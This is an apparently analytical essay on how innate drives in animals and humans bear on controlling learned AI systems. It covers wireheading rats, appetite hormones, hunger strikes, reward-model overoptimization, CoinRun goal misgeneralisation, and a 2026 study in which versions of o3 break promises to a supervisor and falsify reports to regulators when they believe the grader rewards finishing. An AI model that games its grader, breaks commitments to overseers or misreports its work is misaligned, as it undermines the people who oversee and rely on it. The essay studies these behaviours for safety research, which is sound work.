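The brain may also use different cells to stop a meal and to learn from it. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues, in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, studied a group of brainstem neurons that many researchers had linked to fullness. Mice could end a meal normally without activity in these cells, which seem instead to help the animal learn about what it has eaten. If this is right, an experimenter could disable a teaching signal without immediately changing how much the animal eats.

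### An electrode in place of a reward

The audit works only if the artificial signal enters before it. In 1954, psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them press a lever to receive a brief current. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent most of their time pressing. One pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours of testing and almost stopped when the researchers turned off the current.

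In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so persistently that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough to live.

This is the clearest case of wireheading in animals. Hunger must have grown stronger every day, but it did not regain control of the behavior of the rats that starved. The current delivered no nutrients, so no signal from the gut confirmed the reward, but the reward did not depend on one.

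The one-hour limit probably mattered a lot. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats continuous access to both food and stimulation, and the rats pressed the lever for long periods but also ate and slept. An animal that can return to the lever at any time loses little by stopping for a meal. So the rats did not always put stimulation ahead of food, but they could when they had to choose between the two.

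### Cocaine and saccharin

Addictive drugs also activate the reward system without the behavior its signals evolved to encourage, but most rats do not become compulsive users. Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza let 58 rats give themselves cocaine for about three months (*Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat*, 2004). They tested whether each rat kept trying when cocaine was unavailable, worked unusually hard for it, and kept taking it when it came with an electric shock. About 17% met all three criteria, and 41% met none.

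*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), by Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues, reports a similar result. Rats could choose either an intravenous dose of cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin, but not both at once, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse this preference. In a 2010 follow-up from the same laboratory, fewer than 15% of rats chose cocaine, even after the heaviest past use.

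These results count against the idea that a strong artificial reward always takes over. They are less reassuring about whether innate signals achieve their purpose, because the saccharin that most of the rats chose over cocaine is also a counterfeit reward, with no calories. In the 2010 study, most hungry rats also chose real sugar over cocaine. Taste also has the advantage of speed, since it reaches the brain at once, while an injected drug takes several seconds to act.

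The compulsive 17% would matter more for AI than an average suggests, because a developer might run a million copies of one system. If that system resembled the 17%, every copy would have the same problem.

Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), argue that addiction is mainly an excess of wanting. They attribute wanting a reward to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking it to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. On this theory, drugs act on the same mechanism that made the salt lever attractive. If a bodily state can make a rat want something it has only ever found disgusting, a lasting change in the same circuits could make an addict crave a drug they no longer enjoy. An override that changes what an animal wants without retraining is useful for control, but a false trigger can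 produce the same change.

### Pigs that would not bank their coins

Innate behaviour can also override training without any artificial signal. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained thousands of animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank in return for food. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over several weeks they began dropping the coins, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet.

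When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the rooting got worse. A raccoon learned to put a single coin in a box, but with two coins it spent minutes rubbing them together, as raccoons do with food, and would not let go. In both cases the behaviour delayed the reward or lost it.

Byrnes similarly notes that the rats gnawed the salt lever, although gnawing did nothing. A cue that predicts food can apparently trigger innate ways of handling food. In the pigs, the steering subsystem overrode a learned plan that worked, which made them less likely to eat. The Brelands were reporting their experience as trainers, without control groups, so their cases show that this happens but not how often.

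The lesson for AI designers is that a fixed rule can keep its influence and still do harm if it was written for simpler situations than the learned system now handles. Strengthening the reward does not reliably fix this, since extra hunger also strengthened the rooting.

### Plans a rat cannot make

In most of these failures, people built the device that made the failure possible. Olds and Milner wired the lever to the rat's brain, and Lenoir's team fitted the tube that delivered cocaine. The rat did not know that it had a hypothalamus or plan to change the signals reaching it. It only had to press a lever, perhaps by accident at first, and then repeat what worked.

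The success of the hunger circuit is therefore weak evidence about an AGI that understands its own steering subsystem. A mouse doesn't tamper with its gut sensors because it doesn't know they exist and can't reach them. An AGI in the same position might look for a substance that passed the audit, or for a way to send the audit's signal directly, as scientists did with mice.

The failures carry over to AGI somewhat better. If a rat can start wireheading by trial and error, a learner doesn't need to understand its reward circuit to do the same, once it has the opportunity. But unlike a rat, an AGI could be protected by such understanding, as Turner's robot is when it leaves its reward button alone.

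None of these experiments varied the size of the learned system while keeping the steering subsystem the same. Comparing a mouse with an animal that has a larger cortex would not solve this, because the two would also differ in their innate circuits, their bodies and what they had learned.

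## Human cases in which innate drives win or lose

Unlike a lab rat, a person can read about their own hypothalamus, take a drug that acts on it, or decide in advance to resist it. Humans are the only known case of a steering subsystem paired with a planner that understands it, although that understanding is recent and far from complete. Much of the evidence comes from unusual people, such as monks and hunger strikers, who chose their own path rather than being randomly assigned to it. Appetite is the main exception, because doctors can replace a missing appetite signal or imitate one.

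### A missing hunger signal

Body fat releases the hormone leptin, which signals to the hypothalamus roughly how much energy the body has stored. Leptin quiets AgRP neurons, the cells that made mice eat when researchers activated them with light. A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene and make no working leptin. Paz-Filho (2016), in *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity*, counted 38 reported cases.

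*Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and colleagues, 1999) describes a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94.4 kg and looked for food in secret. Given a lunch of 1,670 calories, she quickly ate 1,600 and soon asked for more. Within seven days of starting daily leptin injections, she was eating about as much as her siblings, at the same speed, and had stopped looking for food in secret. She ate 930 calories at the next test meal and lost 16.4 kg in a year.

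She had spent nine years learning how to get food and how much she wanted it, and a single hormone, leptin, changed her behaviour in a week. It isn't clear whether leptin re-weighted her learned values at once, as the salt shortage did in rats, or she relearned them quickly. Relearning could have been fast enough, because a week contains about 20 meals, and at the learning rate of 0.25 used in earlier examples, 20 corrections would remove over 99% of an old value.

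A later report, Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues' *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*, followed her and two other children for up to four years. After two months of leptin, the three ate 45% to 84% less at a test meal. Each child later regained fat at times, and each time the parents noticed the extreme hunger return two to four weeks beforehand. A higher dose reversed the regain. The study had no control group, but the repeated rise and fall is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

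Deliberate effort seems to achieve little without the hormone. According to *Management of Childhood Obesity*, a 2026 review, people with this deficiency have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy. Leptin still works after decades of learned habits. Yupanqui-Lozno, Huertas-Quintero and colleagues (2025), in *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, treated two women in their twenties, whose weights fell from 133 to 85 kg and from 131 to 105 kg in a year. (The sisters' food records from before treatment show fewer than 1,600 calories a day, which is hard to believe at those weights.)

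*The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes brain scans of two people with leptin deficiency as they looked at pictures of food. Before treatment, activity in part of the reward system rose with how much they liked the food, whether or not they had just eaten. After leptin treatment, it did so only when they had been fasting. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is what we would expect if leptin helps the steering subsystem tie the value of food to the body's need for it.

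### Turning appetite down

Semaglutide and tirzepatide, the best-known weight-loss drugs, imitate gut hormones and act on receptors in the hypothalamus and hindbrain, among other places. Martin, Carmichael and colleagues' *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* (2025) reports a trial in which 114 adults received a placebo, tirzepatide or an older drug. Several authors are from Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide. After six weeks, the typical person on tirzepatide ate 72% less at an all-you-can-eat lunch, while the placebo group ate about as much as before. Nausea was more common on tirzepatide and may explain some of the difference.

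People on tirzepatide reported less hunger, fewer cravings and less temptation from nearby food. Their scores for deliberate restraint rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. So they ate less mainly because they wanted less, not because they resisted better. In an earlier trial that Martin and colleagues cite, people on the drug lost up to 20.9% of their weight in 72 weeks, compared with 3.1% on a placebo.

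Many users say the drugs also make them think about food less. *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) describes a survey of about 550 semaglutide users, in which 62% recalled having constant thoughts of food before treatment and 16% reported having them when surveyed. Some patients interviewed for *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* said they could forget to eat. The survey relied on memory, had no comparison group and left out people who had stopped taking the drug. Its results still fit a theory in which an innate signal affects what the planner thinks about as well as which plan it chooses.

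The drive returns when treatment stops. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of various drugs. People who had taken semaglutide or tirzepatide had lost 14.7 kg on average, and regained 9.9 kg within a year of stopping. At that rate they would return to their starting weight after about 18 months, though this is partly extrapolation. The cleanest test is the SURMOUNT-4 trial, in which everyone took tirzepatide for 36 weeks and some then switched to a placebo without knowing it. *Resistant and Refractory Obesity* reports that their weight rose by 14% over the following year, while those who stayed on the drug continued to lose weight.

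So most people did not learn to want less food from months of eating less. West and colleagues found that, after allowing for how much weight people had lost, those who had used diet and exercise programmes regained about 0.3 kg a month less than those who had used drugs. Perhaps they had learned habits that the drug users never needed, but the two groups came from separate sets of trials, so the difference may have another cause. No withdrawal trial has used a validated questionnaire to measure the constant thoughts of food, so it is also unknown whether these return when people stop the drugs.

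Willpower mostly fails against hunger, but drugs such as semaglutide do much better for as long as the person keeps taking them. These drugs are strong evidence that an innate drive can keep its influence over a person who understands it and wants to resist it. They also give that person a way around the drive. Someone who injects semaglutide uses the learned system's knowledge of biology to change what the steering subsystem receives, which is input influence.

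### Refusing food

In 1981, 23 Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland joined a hunger strike for political status, and ten starved to death after 46 to 73 days. Several joined after the first men had died, so they knew they were likely to die too. Some survivors lived only because their families asked doctors to intervene after the men lost consciousness.

The innate signal that these hunger strikers ignored may have been weaker than it seems. According to medical guidance on hunger strikes, hunger pangs usually fade after two or three days without food. The strikers also drank water, and very few protesters refuse water for long. The hunger strikers who become famous are those who starve to death or come close, but most stop well before that.

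Hunger can also dominate people's attention without controlling their actions. In 1944 and 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 conscientious objectors in Minnesota on about half their normal food for 24 weeks, and they lost roughly a quarter of their weight. Most kept to the diet because they wanted to help starving civilians in Europe. But they dreamed about food, read cookbooks and lost interest in nearly everything else, and many overate for months afterwards.

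Resolve cannot defeat every drive. A person who tries to stop breathing will start again within minutes, after fainting if necessary, because the brainstem controls breathing directly and does not depend on making suffocation unpleasant. This control is stronger than reward, but a person can still fool the sensor because most of the urge to breathe comes from rising carbon dioxide. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive lower their carbon dioxide and can then black out from lack of oxygen before they feel a strong need for air.

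### Lifelong celibacy

Most of the world's roughly 400,000 Catholic priests have promised to remain celibate for life, but not all of them do. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former monk, estimated in 1990 that about half of American priests were practising celibacy at any given time. He based this on interviews and case histories, many from priests in therapy, so the true figure could be quite different.

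Even perfect celibacy would be weaker evidence than a fatal hunger strike. Going without sex doesn't kill anyone, and the body doesn't build up a deficit that it must eventually make up. The priesthood may also attract men with weak sex drives. In 2004 the psychologist Anthony Bogaert analysed a British survey of more than 18,000 people, about 1% of whom said they had never felt sexual attraction to anyone.

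### The dispute over anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously underweight, usually with an intense fear of gaining weight. Jon Arcelus and colleagues (2011) combined 36 studies of eating disorders and found about five deaths a year for every 1,000 people with anorexia, nearly six times the expected rate. One in five of those deaths was a suicide.

Researchers disagree about whether anorexia is learned control over a normal drive to eat or a change in the drive itself. The psychiatrist Timothy Walsh argued in 2013 that it begins as dieting, which brings praise and a sense of achievement, and hardens into a habit that continues after the rewards stop. Karin Foerde, Walsh and colleagues (2015) scanned 21 women with anorexia and 21 healthy women while they chose between foods. The patients relied more on the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits,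 and activity there was related to how little they ate the next day.

However, Hunna Watson and colleagues (2019) compared the genes of about 17,000 people who had anorexia with those of 55,000 who didn't, and found that some of the inherited risk overlaps with genes that affect metabolism. Rats, which have no ideal of thinness, can develop something similar. In 1967, Aryeh Routtenberg and Anthony Kuznesof fed rats for one hour a day and gave some a running wheel. The rats with wheels ran more and more, ate less than the others and often died.

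Starvation lowers leptin, which should make people with anorexia hungrier. Gabriella Milos, Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues (2020) gave leptin to three patients, who became less restless and less preoccupied with food and weight within days. If that result holds up, part of the illness would be the steering subsystem's response to starvation. But the study had no control group, so the three patients could have improved for other reasons.

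Both explanations probably apply, since habitual dieting can cause the starvation that then alters the drive. If anorexia is mostly habit, it is the best human example of a learned value that outlasts the signals that produced it and resists change by new ones for years. If it is mostly an altered drive, the learned system may be following a faulty steering subsystem.

In 2018, Pouneh Fazeli and colleagues tested whether strengthening hunger would get women with anorexia to eat. In their trial of 22 women, some took a drug that imitates the hunger hormone ghrelin and the others took a placebo. After four weeks, the treated women had gained slightly more weight, but the difference could have been due to chance.

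### Satisfying a drive without serving its purpose

The United Nations estimated that 874 million women were using modern contraception in 2021. Most of them presumably knew that sex evolved because it leads to children, but this gave them no reason to avoid contraception. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by Scott Alexander that makes the same point. Aliens arrive and explain that they created us and meant us to eat our children. Even if they could prove it, we would refuse to let them correct the mistake.

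Contraception gets around the drive so well because nothing in the steering subsystem checks whether sex has led to a pregnancy. The subsystem does check for the calories that non-nutritive sweeteners such as sucralose lack. In a 2025 trial led by Kathleen Page's laboratory, 75 young adults drank water, sugar water and water with sucralose on different days. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, and about as hungry as after plain water. As with the calorie-free gel that briefly quieted hunger neurons in mice, the sweet taste did not replace the calories. But the drink still served the planner's purpose by giving people a pleasure they wanted without sugar they didn't want.

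### Is evolution the right comparison?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares see such cases as a warning about AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but produced people who want sweetness and sex. Those wants led to survival and children while the options were limited, but once people could invent new options, they invented sucralose and birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained to do what its makers want would likewise end up wanting things that accompanied good results in training, and would pursue them in ways its makers hated once it had the power to.

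Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator, replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2023. He pointed out that evolution selects genomes and never trains a person. The genome builds a reward circuit and some learning rules, and the reward circuit then trains the person's values over a lifetime. A modern person loves ice cream because they ate it and their reward circuit responded, not because an ancestral human's values went wrong in a new environment. On this view, a developer who trains an AI plays the role of the reward circuit, and people usually come to value things their reward circuits reward.

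As in the exchange about salt-starved rats, Byrnes compares AI programmers with the genome, but he notes that programmers could instead run a huge automated search for the whole design, as evolution did. If programmers write the code themselves, Pope's reply seems right about the learned evaluator. Human steering subsystems reward sex, not conception, so a couple who use contraception aren't defying theirs, and the case doesn't show a trained system escaping its trainer.

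But the reply only moves the problem to the choice of what the reward circuit rewards, which AI developers have to make just as evolution did. Evolution tested its rules on enormous numbers of animals, and people still found ways to satisfy them without serving their purpose once they understood enough chemistry. Developers can think ahead, which evolution can't, but they will have done far less testing and may face a planner that finds loopholes much faster. Contraception is therefore good evidence that a learned system can game its reward circuit, but very little evidence about whether it can ignore that circuit.

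### Whether every ideal rests on an innate drive

The hunger strikers and the celibate priests look like better evidence that people can ignore their innate drives. Byrnes would disagree, because he thinks every motive ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, including the ones people are proudest of. The 1981 hunger strikers had comrades, families and a large public following, and about 100,000 people came to the funeral of Bobby Sands, the first to die. On Byrnes's theory, a striker gets a small innate reward each time he imagines how his friends would see him if he held out, and feels something painful when he imagines giving in. The theory explains his refusal to eat as the result of social drives that are together stronger than his hunger.

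He supports the general claim by arguing that reasons have to end somewhere. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and keep asking until the answer is something you already care about. This is a good argument that some motives must be basic, but it does not show that the basic ones are all in the hypothalamus and brainstem, or that a value learned from an innate reward still depends on that reward decades later.

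The claim that the steering subsystem gave rise to a value is separate from the claim that it can still change that value, and control depends mostly on the second. A person might learn to value honesty because it won approval in childhood, then keep the value for life whether or not anyone approves. Byrnes would be right about where the value came from, but the steering subsystem might no longer be able to change it.

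The theory also risks explaining any behavior. If no audience is present, a defender can propose an imagined one, or, if that seems unlikely, a drive for beauty or curiosity. To make the theory testable, Byrnes would have to list the innate drives in advance and say which ones support a given ideal. Researchers could then weaken a drive and see whether the ideal persists, much as doctors already weaken appetite. If someone still made sacrifices for the same cause after years with the approval drive switched off, and the other listed drives were ruled out, the value would no longer depend on an innate signal. No known drug is precise enough for this experiment.

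Refuting the claim about origins would require finding a person who had lacked the relevant drives since birth but developed the ideal anyway. Byrnes's observation that high-functioning sociopaths understand ethics without being moved by it gives the claim only limited support, because psychiatrists diagnose such people partly by their lack of remorse and concern for others. Someone with the same innate deficit who had come to care about strangers might never get the diagnosis.

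Even if Byrnes is right, that is only partly reassuring for a designer. Suppose an AI has one reward for staying within its instructions and another for its users' approval. If it breaks its instructions to please a user, the steering subsystem as a whole is still in control, but the approval reward has outweighed the one meant to keep the AI safe. The designer could respond by reweighting the two rewards, which would not work on an AI that had stopped responding to its rewards.

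### Drives that nobody designed for obedience

Human drives evolved because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, not to keep a clever planner under someone else's control. Their failures may therefore make controlling a learned evaluator look harder than it is. An engineer who wanted to prevent hunger strikes would not let hunger fade after three days, and one who wanted to prevent contraception would reward pregnancy as well as sex.

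The cases in which innate drives win may be equally misleading. Hunger has a target that the body can measure, and evolution has refined it over hundreds of millions of years. A first attempt at a drive for honesty would have neither advantage. People also die, tire easily and need each other, which limits how far they can escape a drive.

Copying human social instincts into an AGI, as Byrnes has considered, could also copy their unpredictability. The steering subsystem can make people care what their friends think of them without determining who those friends are. The drives that led Keys's volunteers to go hungry to help strangers also led some people to starve themselves for causes that others considered terrible.

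## Experiments on artificial agents

AI developers, unlike evolution, design rewards to control a learner. They can also keep the reward the same, enlarge the learner and train it again, which nobody can do with a mouse or a person. But nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so every experiment uses a system that lacks part of that design.

| System | Source of reward | Learned evaluator | Starts blank? | How it chooses actions |
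|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game players | The game's score | Yes | Yes | Takes the action its evaluator scores highest |
| Players of CoinRun, a platform game | A coin | Only during training | Yes | Reacts to the screen |
| Language models trained against a learned judge | A frozen neural network | Only during training | No | Writes the answer directly |
| OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning | Automated graders | Not public | No | Reasons in text first |

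The Atari-playing agents most closely reproduce the relationship between a fixed reward and a learned evaluator, but they don't plan with a world model. The language models know a lot about the world, including how companies train AI, but they learned most of it before they received any reward.

Metoyer's simulated agents had a more brain-like steering subsystem than any of these. They earned reward by reducing three needs, though their world was tiny. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues described many proposals for applying neuroscience to AI safety as still embryonic.

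### Value estimates that run away

Drift is easiest to measure when the true value cannot exceed a known limit. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained agents on 57 Atari games and limited every reward to between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most that any situation can be worth is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

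An estimate above 100 must therefore be wrong. The researchers called such estimates "soft divergence" and looked for them in 336 versions of the agent, running each version three times on every game. Every version used a neural network, bootstrapping and replayed experience, so all met the conditions of the deadly triad.

No run's value estimates grew without limit, but in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, they went past 100 at some point. Estimates often climbed above a million and then returned to a plausible level.

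| Learning rule | What changed | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Steps of real reward before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Plain Q-learning | Size of the network, from smaller to larger | Rose from 53% to 67% |
| Plain Q-learning | Replay that favours surprising events, from none to heavy | Rose from 52% to 77% |
| Double Q-learning | Size of the network | Stayed at about 10% |
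| Double Q-learning | Replay that favours surprising events, from none to heavy | Rose from 2% to 23% |

The first row is consistent with the algebra of drift, because an evaluator that uses ten steps of real reward relies less on its own predictions. The replay results are also consistent with it, because favouring surprising events makes the training more off-policy.

The effect of network size bears most directly on control, since the reward stayed the same while the evaluator grew. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a larger network can keep the values of different situations more separate. With plain Q-learning they found the opposite. Double Q-learning removed the effect. It uses one copy of the network to choose the best action and another to score it, so an accidental overestimate in one copy is less likely to raise the target. A growing evaluator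 therefore doesn't have to drift more, if it has a suitable learning rule. (The largest network had only eight times as many units per layer as the smallest, and both were minute by current standards.)

Van Hasselt and colleagues also explored why the values came back down. They added a second adjustable number to the standard example behind the bakery runaway, in which a single adjustable number sets the value of two places. The values still rose sharply at first, but then fell to the correct value, zero. A richer evaluator may therefore recover where a very simple one would not.

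Agents with soft divergence generally played worse, but some played well with estimates of around 1,000 because they still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Judging these agents only by the size of their prediction error would have made their play seem worse than it was.

The recoveries are less reassuring for a brain-like AGI than for an Atari agent, which keeps playing and so keeps getting new evidence from the score. The study did not test what happens when rewards become very rare, which is where the formula for random drift gives the largest errors.

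Recent textbooks still treat the problem as manageable but not solved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the guarantees for evaluators with a separate entry for each situation do not automatically apply to neural networks, and *Learning to Play* (2026) says that training can still diverge. Much recent work on language models avoids the problem by not using a learned evaluator. For example, a popular method called GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Such experiments can reveal gaming but not drift in a learned evaluator.

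### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

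"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards, like the two rules about lying in the reporting example. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it. This is encouraging if the designer knows which two rules to separate, but much less so if they haven't thought of the second rule.

The agents were ignoring the reward rather than gaming it, since running to the end no longer earned anything. Training had also finished, so they could not learn from the mistake. An agent that kept learning would probably have corrected it.

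What the CoinRun result implies for a brain-like AGI depends on which part of the agent learned the wrong goal. In a CoinRun agent, the policy chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. The critic helps train the policy but doesn't affect its actions after training, so an agent could run past the coin even if its critic gave the coin a high value. In Byrnes's design, the evaluator scores plans before the agent acts, so a mistaken evaluator would cause this error, though an accurate one could prevent it. The CoinRun agent's route alone doesn't show whether its critic was wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the critic's predictions near the coin with its predictions near the end of the level.

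### A small judge and a large learner

CoinRun has a perfect reward, because the game can detect whether the agent has touched the coin. The reward code for a brain-like AGI would be an imperfect measure of what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained against this kind of imperfect reward.

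In one experiment, researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human opinions are expensive to collect. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences from 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller reward models, and tracked the score that the gold model would have given. The language model had 1.2 billion parameters, 400 times as many as the smallest reward model.

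The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the judge's own score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the gold score with

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the learner from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly exploiting the judge's errors reduces those gains. The researchers also had the model write n answers and the judge pick the best, and in that case the formula was d × (α − βd), with different coefficients. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

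In the reinforcement learning runs, α was almost the same for every judge, while β fell smoothly as the judge grew. Small differences in β can matter a lot. In this invented example α is 0.6 for both judges:

| Distance d | Gold score with a weaker judge (β = 0.2) | Gold score with a stronger judge (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 7.4 | 1.5 (the peak) | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 3.0 (the peak) |
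| 50 | −9.1 | 0.7 |

Reducing β by a quarter doubles the best achievable score and lets training go almost three times as far before it does harm. With the weaker judge, training to a distance of 20 eliminates the entire gain.

Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge stays small and the learner grows, which is the case that matters for control. They used a judge of 12 million parameters with learners of 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both learners, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Results were similar with a judge of 3 billion parameters. The larger learner gained less from training, mainly because it was better to begin with.

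This result is the most direct experimental support for the idea that a small teacher can train a much larger learner. The larger of the two learners was five times the size of the smaller and did not exploit the judge more. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not expect these models to be able to deliberately manipulate a judge. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

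A judge's accuracy may also matter more than its size. The experiments gave weak evidence that two judges with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. That would favour precise detectors, such as a sensor for sugar, but it would not help with a concept like honesty. Judges of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

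Developers often penalize the learner for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did not help much and had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Updating the judge looks more promising. If developers train a new judge partway through, on comparisons of the learner's latest answers, the formula predicts an improvement of β × d × log k, where k is the number of stages. In the invented example, replacing the weaker judge once, halfway to a distance of 20, would raise the final score from 0 to about 2.8. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same for every new judge, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. A steering subsystem that does not change on its own would miss this improvement unless people kept rewriting it.

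*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in language models that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate judge. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, but correcting for length did not stop the exploitation.

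### Models that follow the grader

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to reason about their graders, but by 2026 some models could. When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward from the grader behaves the same as one that seeks to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

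Researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same test. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in the prompt, made the model less likely to dismiss them as part of a test.

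The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

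The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any fake documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it keep its promise in most cases. If control is judged by whether changing a reward changes behaviour, reinforcement learning had made this model easier to control. It had also made the model's honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. The model might go back to breaking promises if it concluded that nobody was grading honesty.

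The method also worked with preferences that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users, leadership or a fictional European law increased during training. Its preferences among those other three changed much less, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

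As a check, the researchers tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one measure of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood had independently judged that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. The researchers never changed the reward, only the model's beliefs about it. They also can't tell whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal. In the second case, the model might stop trying to please the grader as soon as the grader no longer had power over it.

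In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous writer vigji (2026) made a first attempt to repeat the finding on a different model and did not find the effect. The model was Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably, and had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. So it isn't clear how widely the o3 result applies.

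### Why following the grader might spread

One explanation for the trend in o3 uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring. In reinforcement learning, attempts at a task correspond to carriers and reward to offspring.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes the model repeat its attempts in proportion to their success, the share that involve thinking about the grader becomes

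(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 61% after ten rounds. The share grows as long as the trait occurs more often in successful attempts, even if it doesn't cause the success.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. Whether a feature correlated with correct answers at the start indicated the direction of its later change, though the size and timing of the change varied. The test lasted only 20 training steps, so it supports the equation but does not show what a long training run would produce.

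Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. They report that it held up across several training methods and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

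If 1,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can benefit from just 10, but a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach the same conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start.

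Varied training led the CoinRun agents to pursue the coin instead of the right-hand end of the level, but it may also lead a more sophisticated agent to pursue whatever its grader rewards. This is a problem for designers of a brain-like AGI, which would have very varied experience, all scored by one steering subsystem. The CoinRun result is experimental, but the argument that variety favours reward-seeking is still mostly theoretical.

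### Tampering with tests and sensors

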